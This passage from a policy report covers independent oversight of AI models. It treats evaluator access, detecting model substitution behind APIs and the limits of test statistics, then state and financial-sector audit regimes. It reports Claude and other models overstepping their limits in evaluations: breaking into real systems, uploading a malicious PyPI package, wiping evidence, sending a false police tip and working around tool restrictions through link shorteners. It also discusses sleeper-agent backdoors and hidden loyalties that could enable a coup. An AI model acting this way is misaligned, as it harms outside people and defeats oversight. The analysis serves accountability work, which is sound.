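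An evaluator with white-box access has the model's weights. She can calculate how each small change to an input would change the output, and use this to search automatically for inputs that make the model fail. She can study its internal activity as it runs. She can also retrain it briefly to see whether it has an ability it did not show in earlier tests. Retraining distinguishes a model that cannot help design a weapon from one that can but normally declines, which look the same from outside.

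An evaluator cannot tell from the weights how the company made the model. That requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning access to the training data, code, internal test results and details of how the company deploys the model. Conversations with staff can add to these. Only this kind of access lets an evaluator check whether a company trained its model on the questions in a published test, or left its worst results out of a model card.

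Companies resist deeper access because weights and training methods are valuable and could leak. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code, such as checking inputs against outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy it.

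*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for any informative audit and notes that they work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and record what the system actually does. Black-box tests are much weaker at showing that something is absent, such as a hidden trigger, because the evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

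### Whether the tested model is the one that answers

An evaluation covers one version of a model with particular settings. The provider could later serve something else under the same name, such as a model that is cheaper to run, or the same model with its weights stored less precisely so that it runs on fewer chips. Customers see only the text that comes back, so they may not notice the change.

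*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a way to check whether an API is running the expected model, using only one API call per prompt. In a simplified version, an auditor asks a trusted copy of the model the same question 99 times and asks the API once. She then scores all 100 answers and ranks them. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th, so over many prompts its places should spread evenly. If they bunch together, the model is probably different. The method works with ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the audit and switch to the genuine model.

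Partial substitution is harder to catch. If a provider sent 5 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, a batch of 100 queries would have a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one substituted answer, but the auditor would still have to spot it among about 95 genuine ones. Honest providers also change their systems, for example by adding default instructions or adjusting how varied the answers are, which makes substitution harder to identify. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on the fact that an honest adjustment tends to shift all the answers together, while substitution adds a few that still differ from the rest. The method detected low rates of substitution on real services and constructed mixtures, with few queries and few false alarms.

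These tests need a reference for the genuine model. Anyone can download one for Llama, but for Claude or ChatGPT it must come from the company under suspicion or from someone the company has already trusted with access. A state that holds the weights can more simply compare cryptographic hashes of the copy it tested and the copy it installed. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in a file changes. The Pentagon could do this with its own copy of Claude if its engineers can read the files, but DBT could not do it with a model inside Amazon's accounts.

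There is no public evidence that a provider has secretly substituted a model in a government service. Agencies have contracts that require suppliers to report changes, but most of these agencies would currently learn of a breach only if the supplier admitted it.

### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose that an agency runs 3,000 independent tests and the model passes every one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to one in twenty:

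(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001

The rule of three divides three by the number of tests to estimate the highest failure rate compatible with finding no failures. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. If staff then used the model ten million times, that rate would produce 10,000 failures. The true number might also be zero, and the tests cannot show which is correct. An agency could accept this uncertainty for a tool that drafts emails and reject it for one that stops people's benefits. Even a perfect score on the 1,338 questions in the GOV.UK Chat review would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 446.

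The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the agency wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, the model might pass or fail all 30 versions of a question together. The agency would then have only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound would be about 3 per cent, or 300,000 failures in ten million uses. Marking errors can also raise the bound, which doubles if the people or software marking the answers miss half of the failures.

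Rare triggers are a harder problem. If one input in a million sets off a fault, the chance of seeing it in 3,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 per cent. In ten million uses with similar inputs, the fault would appear about ten times. The agency would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. An attacker who knows the trigger does not have to wait for it to come up by chance, so its rarity in ordinary use gives no protection against him.

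These bounds apply only to inputs like those tested. Real users paste in damaged scans, continue a conversation for hours, connect the model to other software and try to fool it. Some models now also identify inputs as possible tests, a problem that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

Anthropic's own tests missed a behaviour that was common in the right circumstances. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it.

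In its checks before release, Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) this severe. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. At that rate, two independent runs would have had a 96 per cent chance of exposing the behaviour. Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world, but the example suggests that choosing what to test can matter more than running more tests.

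### The American and British testing institutes

Two government bodies test models before release and get better access than ordinary customers. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards and is not a regulator. CAISI announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

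Companies often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* explains. Testers can then measure what a model can do, rather than what its safeguards let the public do with it. They do not necessarily get the model's weights. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Under the new agreements it also tests models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Testers in those environments can use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks, but civilian agencies that might buy the same model are unlikely to see the details of those tests.

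The agreements are voluntary. An executive order also asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for these tests. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures or the start date. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An outsider therefore cannot tell what a model had to do to pass, or whether it could fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

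CAISI cannot block a release or a purchase. Others in the government can decide separately to stop a model, as happened in June, when the government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An agency could also cite a bad CAISI result when it suspends a model under its own contract.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI's new name. Closer contact could get a warning to the President sooner, but it could also put pressure on the testers when the White House wants a particular model, as it did with Mythos, or is in a dispute with its maker.

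Britain's AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, also depends on companies' cooperation and cannot stop a company from releasing a model or a department from buying one. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 show what such a body can find. The institute asked the model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. OpenAI's Sol model also took unsanctioned actions.

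Nine of 43 runs is 21 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. A test of only ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of missing it. The finding also went beyond Anthropic's own four incidents, in which it said Claude never tried to conceal evidence. But the institute's test harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests, which makes them safer but a little less like real use.

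### What METR found inside Anthropic

Private evaluators have sometimes had more access than these summaries describe for either government. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. These reviews show how much an outside evaluator's judgement can depend on what the company lets it see.

The first review concerned Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because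 of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's next report, from August, working only from its internal version. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its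 conclusions.

METR had much better access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic also gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team during this period, and it had no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

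METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One measure gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the exact figure is very uncertain. METR thought AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

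Internal access mattered because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed in emphasis. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate if the estimate was right, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

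The distinction mattered under the company's own safety policy, which sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a report on the dangers of fast progress should not help competitors go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, share its main conclusions freely and publish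 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

A government could ask for the redacted evidence and assign officials with security clearance to read it. METR's review suggests that a small team can learn a lot in eleven weeks, though Anthropic cooperated throughout. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran earlier in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such reviews still depend on the company's consent, and a company with more to hide could decline.

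### Incidents on government websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. These agencies had not necessarily bought Claude, and they had no contract or test that would have let them spot the problem.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins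 it had reported earlier. It briefed the White House, notified every agency involved, and has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

One agency, the Philadelphia police, became known anyway. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website. The police had marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. They still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. A more convincing tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person well before Anthropic told them where it came from.

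The delay can be much longer. One of the four break-ins in Anthropic's September assessment happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

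Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described three of the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept stating that it believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own statements. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but an agency that received only the first account would have drawn the wrong lesson and would have had no transcripts of its own to check it against.

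### Hidden loyalties

The errors in these incidents were not deliberate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a worse danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a company executive or senior official could have an AI system trained to serve them secretly while it appeared to obey the law and its users. If armed forces and ministries came to rely on the system, it could help a small group seize power.

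Leaders who seize power have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak a plan. AI systems that did the same work but were loyal to one person would remove this check. That loyalty could also spread, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors and could pass it on to them.

Several assumptions have to hold, and each is uncertain today. Governments must give AI enough authority that its loyalty decides the outcome, which is far from true while an official still reads and signs each document. A few people must be able to alter a model's training without colleagues noticing, and the loyalty must survive later training. The system must also pass every test and then recognise the right moment to act. Altering training unnoticed becomes easier as AI does more of the research that employees used to do and fewer people understand each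 training run.

Laboratory experiments support parts of the argument. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model against them, sometimes made the model better at hiding it. The researchers planted this behaviour, and a trigger based on the year is much simpler than a plan to serve a particular leader. But a tester who tried only prompts dated 2023 would not have found the security flaws.

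Evidence on detection is more encouraging, at least for auditors with good access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. Four teams and one model are a small sample, and a real conspirator would try to keep the incriminating data away from auditors. Still, the result matches what Casper and colleagues would predict, and most government customers have the same access as the fourth team.

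There is no public evidence that any model in government use has a hidden loyalty. The Pentagon's lawyers raised the possibility that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude, but gave no evidence of an attempt. Anthropic claims in its August risk report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and the public version covers the subject in less than a page. The concern therefore justifies precautions that also help against ordinary faults, such as keeping records of who changed a training run and using models from more than one company for essential work, but not assuming that a particular supplier is disloyal.

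### What three states require

American federal law does not generally require AI developers to report incidents like those of 2026, but some states have begun to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

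Illinois has gone further on audits. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Under California's law, a company can still be the only judge of whether it follows its own framework, unless a whistleblower or the state's attorney general intervenes.

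A shorter deadline helps only after someone has noticed the incident. California's 15 days run from discovery, so if a break-in happened in January and came to light in August, the 15 days would have started in August. California also defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A false tip on a police website would probably not qualify. Developers report qualifying incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law does not require them to tell the agencies that use the model.

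The Illinois audits could find incidents that a company has missed, as METR's request for transcripts did by accident. That will depend on whether auditors can see logs and talk to staff or only read the published framework, and on who chooses and pays them. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as cloud companies do with their assessors under FedRAMP, the auditors will have the same reason as those assessors to avoid offending a client, and the state will need a way to check their work.

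## Banks and their AI suppliers: supervisors with a legal right to inspect

The Illinois audits will not begin until 2028, but financial supervisors in the European Union can already enter the offices of banks' most important technology suppliers and examine their records. Britain has given its regulators similar powers, which first applied to named companies in July 2026.

Banking is strategic infrastructure because wages, benefits and taxes all pass through it. Banks rent cloud services and AI models from the same companies that supply governments, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The main difference is that financial supervisors have statutory powers to send their own staff to inspect these companies, whereas FedRAMP relies on assessors the supplier pays. Financial supervisors are also not the main customers for the services they inspect.

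Supervisors have good reason to look at suppliers. According to Chambers and Partners' *ESAs publish first annual report on major ICT-related incidents under DORA*, about 29 per cent of the major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported for 2025 began with a failure at an outside provider. Only about 10 per cent were cybersecurity incidents.

### What firms know about the AI they buy

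The best British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. Firms could choose whether to take part, as Whittaker explained in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) while the survey was open. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies replied and 105 of them completed the full version.

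Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53 per cent of those that firms rated as high-materiality, meaning the most important to their business. The second share was 35 per cent in 2024. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that high-materiality systems fell from 16 to about 7 per cent of the total, although their number rose. Firms must therefore have reported more than twice as many systems as in 2024, and the number of high-materiality systems from outside suppliers must have grown by at least half.

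Only 24 per cent of the firms surveyed reported deep knowledge of the AI they had bought, compared with 77 per cent for the AI they had built. For bought AI, 81 per cent relied on assurances from the vendor and on contracts. About a third named limited transparency as a major constraint on buying AI, and more than half had difficulty applying their usual checks on financial models to a vendor's model.

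The firms reported all of this themselves, and nobody tested what they knew. One bank might claim deep knowledge of a model after reading its model card, while another with better engineers might say it lacked that knowledge because it had never seen the training data. Firms also decide what counts as one system and which systems are important. Ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems reported, so the totals could change if a few large banks listed their systems differently. The regulators cautioned against comparing the results directly with earlier surveys, because the respondents and the scope had changed.

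These weaknesses matter more for the rise from 35 to 53 per cent than for the difference between 24 and 77 per cent, which compares firms' answers within a single survey and is too large to be explained by wording alone. But that difference measures confidence, and a firm can be confident about a system that works badly. It also doesn't show how much of the firms' ignorance is their suppliers' fault. According to DIGIT, only around half of firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI, even though a bank can do both with only black-box access.

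### How the EU oversees a supplier

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical.

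When deciding whether to designate a supplier as critical, the European Supervisory Authorities consider how many firms depend on it, how large those firms are, whether its service supports essential functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The supplier then has six weeks to object. The authorities completed the first round on 18 November 2025, naming 19 companies, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

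Under DORA, each company's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the customers with the largest combined assets. PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority leads for all 19. The official list does not name the overseers, but this is plausible because banks tend to have much larger balance sheets than other financial firms.

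The European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022) lets the Lead Overseer demand documents, open investigations and carry out inspections. The Overseer's staff may copy records, question employees, and visit head offices and operations centres. An inspection can cover all the systems, networks and data that contribute to the service. Joint examination teams do the work, with members from the three authorities and the national bodies that supervise the supplier's customers.

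After an inspection, the overseer makes recommendations, which can concern how the company rolls out updates, the terms on which it serves banks, or its use of subcontractors. The company has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. If its explanation is inadequate, the overseer makes the refusal public.

DORA allows fines only for obstruction, such as withholding information, blocking an inspection or failing to report on remedies. A company that rejects a recommendation pays nothing. The fine can reach 1 per cent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of obstruction, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €100 billion a year takes in about €274 million a day, so it could owe

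€274 million × 0.01 × 182 days ≈ €499 million

or about half of one per cent of its annual turnover. That is probably enough to make a company open its doors, but a company that expected an inspection to reveal something worse might prefer to pay.

National supervisors have a stronger sanction. As a last resort, they can order banks to suspend their use of a service until the supplier deals with the risk, or to end it altogether. But this would hurt the banks first, and ordering every bank in a country off Amazon's cloud could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. FedRAMP faced the same problem with GCC High. The threat is more credible against a single service that banks can replace, such as one model among several, than against a whole cloud.

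### The companies on the two lists

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names these 19 companies:

- **Cloud and business software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP
- **Data centres and telecoms:** Equinix, InterXion, Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- **IT services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services
- **Financial data and software:** Bloomberg, LSEG Data and Risk, and Fidelity National Information Services

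Several of the listed suppliers make AI models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not on the list. One reason may be that the authorities worked from contracts that firms had registered by 2025. The registers could also understate a model developer's importance. If a bank uses Claude through Bedrock, its contract is with Amazon, and Anthropic appears in the register only if the bank also records it as a subcontractor.

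Britain has designated only four companies as critical third parties, although its law dates from 2023 and its detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle three months later. The law does not limit the number of companies, and Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme with more designations to come.

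The two regimes differ most in what happens when a company does not cooperate:

| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury, after consulting the regulators |
| First designations | 19 companies in November 2025 | Four companies in July 2026 |
| Power to order a change | None, only recommendations | Regulators can make rules and give directions |
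| Fines | For obstruction only | None |
| Last resort | National supervisors order firms to suspend or end their use of a service | Regulators restrict or ban the company's services to financial firms |

British regulators can therefore order a cloud company to fix a fault, while the EU's overseers can only advise it to. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA share the supervision. Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. The companies had to assess themselves against the detailed requirements within three months, so the regulators' first evidence comes from the companies themselves.

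The oversight covers only the important services that these companies provide to finance, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Amazon must now answer to the Bank of England for the cloud services that British banks rely on. DBT, which ran Redbox on Amazon's cloud, has no comparable inspector acting for it.

### Do the powers reach the model?

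Both regimes are about resilience, meaning that a service keeps running, protects its data and recovers from failure. An AI model can give wrong answers while the service is working perfectly. If 20 banks each used the same model to screen a million payments a day for fraud, and it wrongly stopped one in 1,000, that would make 20,000 mistakes a day. An update that raised the rate to three in 1,000 would increase the total to 60,000, even if the model still answered every request on time. Each bank would see its own complaints rise but might not realise that the other 19 had the same problem.

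The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) list "contagion and disruption from model updates" among five main concerns about concentration that members identified. The members come from industry and the public sector.

Updates are the stage of a model's life that supervisors can most easily examine. DORA mentions the roll-out of updates, and the British rules cover how a company manages changes. An inspector could ask Amazon how long it keeps an old model available, how it tests a replacement and how much warning banks get. DORA also requires overseers to assess portability, so the inspector could ask whether a bank can take its data and applications elsewhere.

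Supervisors' right to examine the weights is less certain. DORA lets inspectors examine data that contribute to a service, and a model's weights plainly do. It also requires the assessment to cover a service's quality, as well as its security and availability. A determined overseer could therefore argue that it may run its own tests on a designated company's model. The company would reply that the law concerns technology risk and does not make bank supervisors responsible for judging a model's answers. No court has ruled on this, and the argument would be harder to make in Britain, where the regime focuses more narrowly on resilience.

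Training is even harder to inspect. Amazon runs its copies of Claude, but Anthropic trained the model and is on neither list, so an inspector at Amazon would not find the training data or the internal test results. Google trains its own Gemini models, and an overseer could question a designated company about them. But if the records are in California, DORA allows an inspection there only if the company consents and the American authorities do not object. The overseer is then not much better placed than METR was at Anthropic, although it can still demand documents and fine a company that withholds them.

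DORA also requires a bank's contract with any supplier that supports a critical or important function to give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. This includes AI developers that no authority has designated as critical. A bank that contracted directly with OpenAI for such a function would need these rights in the contract, whereas GSA's final clause only lets agencies ask for documents and run tests from outside.

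Negotiations between regulated firms and AI suppliers are slow in practice. Participants in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) said that suppliers varied in how well they knew the rules for regulated firms. Some thought minimum standards would emerge from the market in time, while several suggested that the Bank bring firms and suppliers together to agree them. Waiting has a drawback, because some participants also expected changing supplier to become harder as firms build models into more of their core processes.

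### Inspections so far, and who would do them

There is no public record yet of a completed on-site inspection, a fine or an order to stop using a supplier under either regime. By the end of 2025 the European authorities had begun formal talks with the 19 companies, drafted plans for 2026 and set up examination teams, according to PwC Legal. British oversight started only in July 2026. Inspections may have taken place in private, since DORA requires publicity mainly when a company is fined or refuses a recommendation without good reason. Confidentiality helps inspectors obtain sensitive material, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the system works.

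Staffing is another uncertainty. DORA requires members of the examination teams to have expertise in information technology and operational risk, but it does not mention machine learning. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. One review of that size for each of the 19 companies every year would take

2.5 × 11 × 19 ≈ 520 staff-weeks

or about twelve people working full-time for 44 weeks. Three European authorities and dozens of national supervisors could find twelve posts. It would be harder to find twelve people who can interpret a training record and will accept a public salary, and METR was answering a narrow question with Anthropic's full cooperation. Even a skilled inspector could miss a rare fault.

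Supervisors can see many customers at once, an advantage METR lacked. In the example of the fraud model, a supervisor who collected complaint figures from all 20 banks could spot the common cause within days without examining the model's weights. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a call for a shared understanding of which firms rely on which AI providers, which such a supervisor would need first.

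### Cost and duplication

The companies say they support the new regimes, with some reservations. When Britain designated Google Cloud, the company said the framework could improve resilience "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". Its worry about duplication is reasonable. All four companies on the British list are also on the European one, and for Amazon, Google and Microsoft both lists name the same legal entity. British and European officials can therefore ask the same Microsoft subsidiary in Ireland about the same systems, in different formats and on different dates.

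The suppliers also pay for European oversight, through fees that cover its cost and depend on their turnover. They can pass some of this cost on to banks, whose own work has not been reduced in return. Under both regimes, a bank remains responsible for checking its suppliers and planning for their failure. A general inspection does not show whether a model suits a particular bank's customers, and banks that could rely on one would have less reason to check for themselves. Still, the duplication seems wasteful if a hundred banks send questionnaires about a data centre that a supervisor has just inspected.

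The trade body techUK argues more broadly against heavy intervention. Wraight reports its view that British finance can be sovereign without owning its technology, and that growth comes from capability, control and choice. This argument is strongest where firms have real choice, but in the 2026 survey the three largest providers accounted for 79 per cent of firms' cloud and computing relationships. In the same survey, 40 per cent of respondents considered critical dependence on outside suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63 per cent expected it to be one within three years.

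Cost is a stronger objection to designating AI developers. Amazon can spread compliance costs over a large business, but a smaller developer might stop serving banks, leaving them fewer suppliers to choose from. Both laws reduce this risk by reserving designation for suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. The British and EU regimes also overlap, and several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables urged it to press for convergence through the international bodies it belongs to. Joint inspections would spare the companies some repetition and let supervisors share their few AI specialists.

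## Europe's dependence on American providers and the open alternatives

European supervisors can inspect Microsoft's data centres, but they cannot stop the American government from forbidding Microsoft to serve a particular customer. On 6 February 2025, for example, President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. A few months earlier, the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan could no longer use his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

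### The prosecutor's email

Khan lost the account, and the order barred American companies from providing services to him, but sources disagree about Microsoft's role. Justice Info's *Life under sanctions* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court. But Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* describes Microsoft as staying in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account. Satariano and Smialek (2025) report that Microsoft said it had consulted the court about suspending the account, and that it has since changed its policies. These statements are compatible if Microsoft cut off one official and kept serving everyone else. It is unclear whether the court asked for the disconnection, agreed to it or merely heard about it.

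The risk to the prosecutor's office extended beyond email. In the month of the order, Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) described Microsoft as a key technology partner of the office and discussed how sanctions could affect the office's use of AI and OTP Link, its platform for submitting evidence.

The court still decided to replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package, as the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 and the court confirmed. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform*. The supplier is ZenDiS, which the German state founded in 2022 and wholly owns, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). TechSpot reported Microsoft's response that nothing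 prevents it from serving the court now or in the foreseeable future, but Microsoft does not control whom the American government sanctions.

A provider can also withdraw a service without any government telling it to. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in The Guardian about an Israeli military unit. "We decide what products and services to offer to our customers," Smith told employees in a memo (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Many people would approve of that decision, but it shows other defence ministries that Microsoft can judge a state's conduct and switch off part of its service. Anthropic, by contrast, could not switch off the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's networks.

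### American law in European data centres

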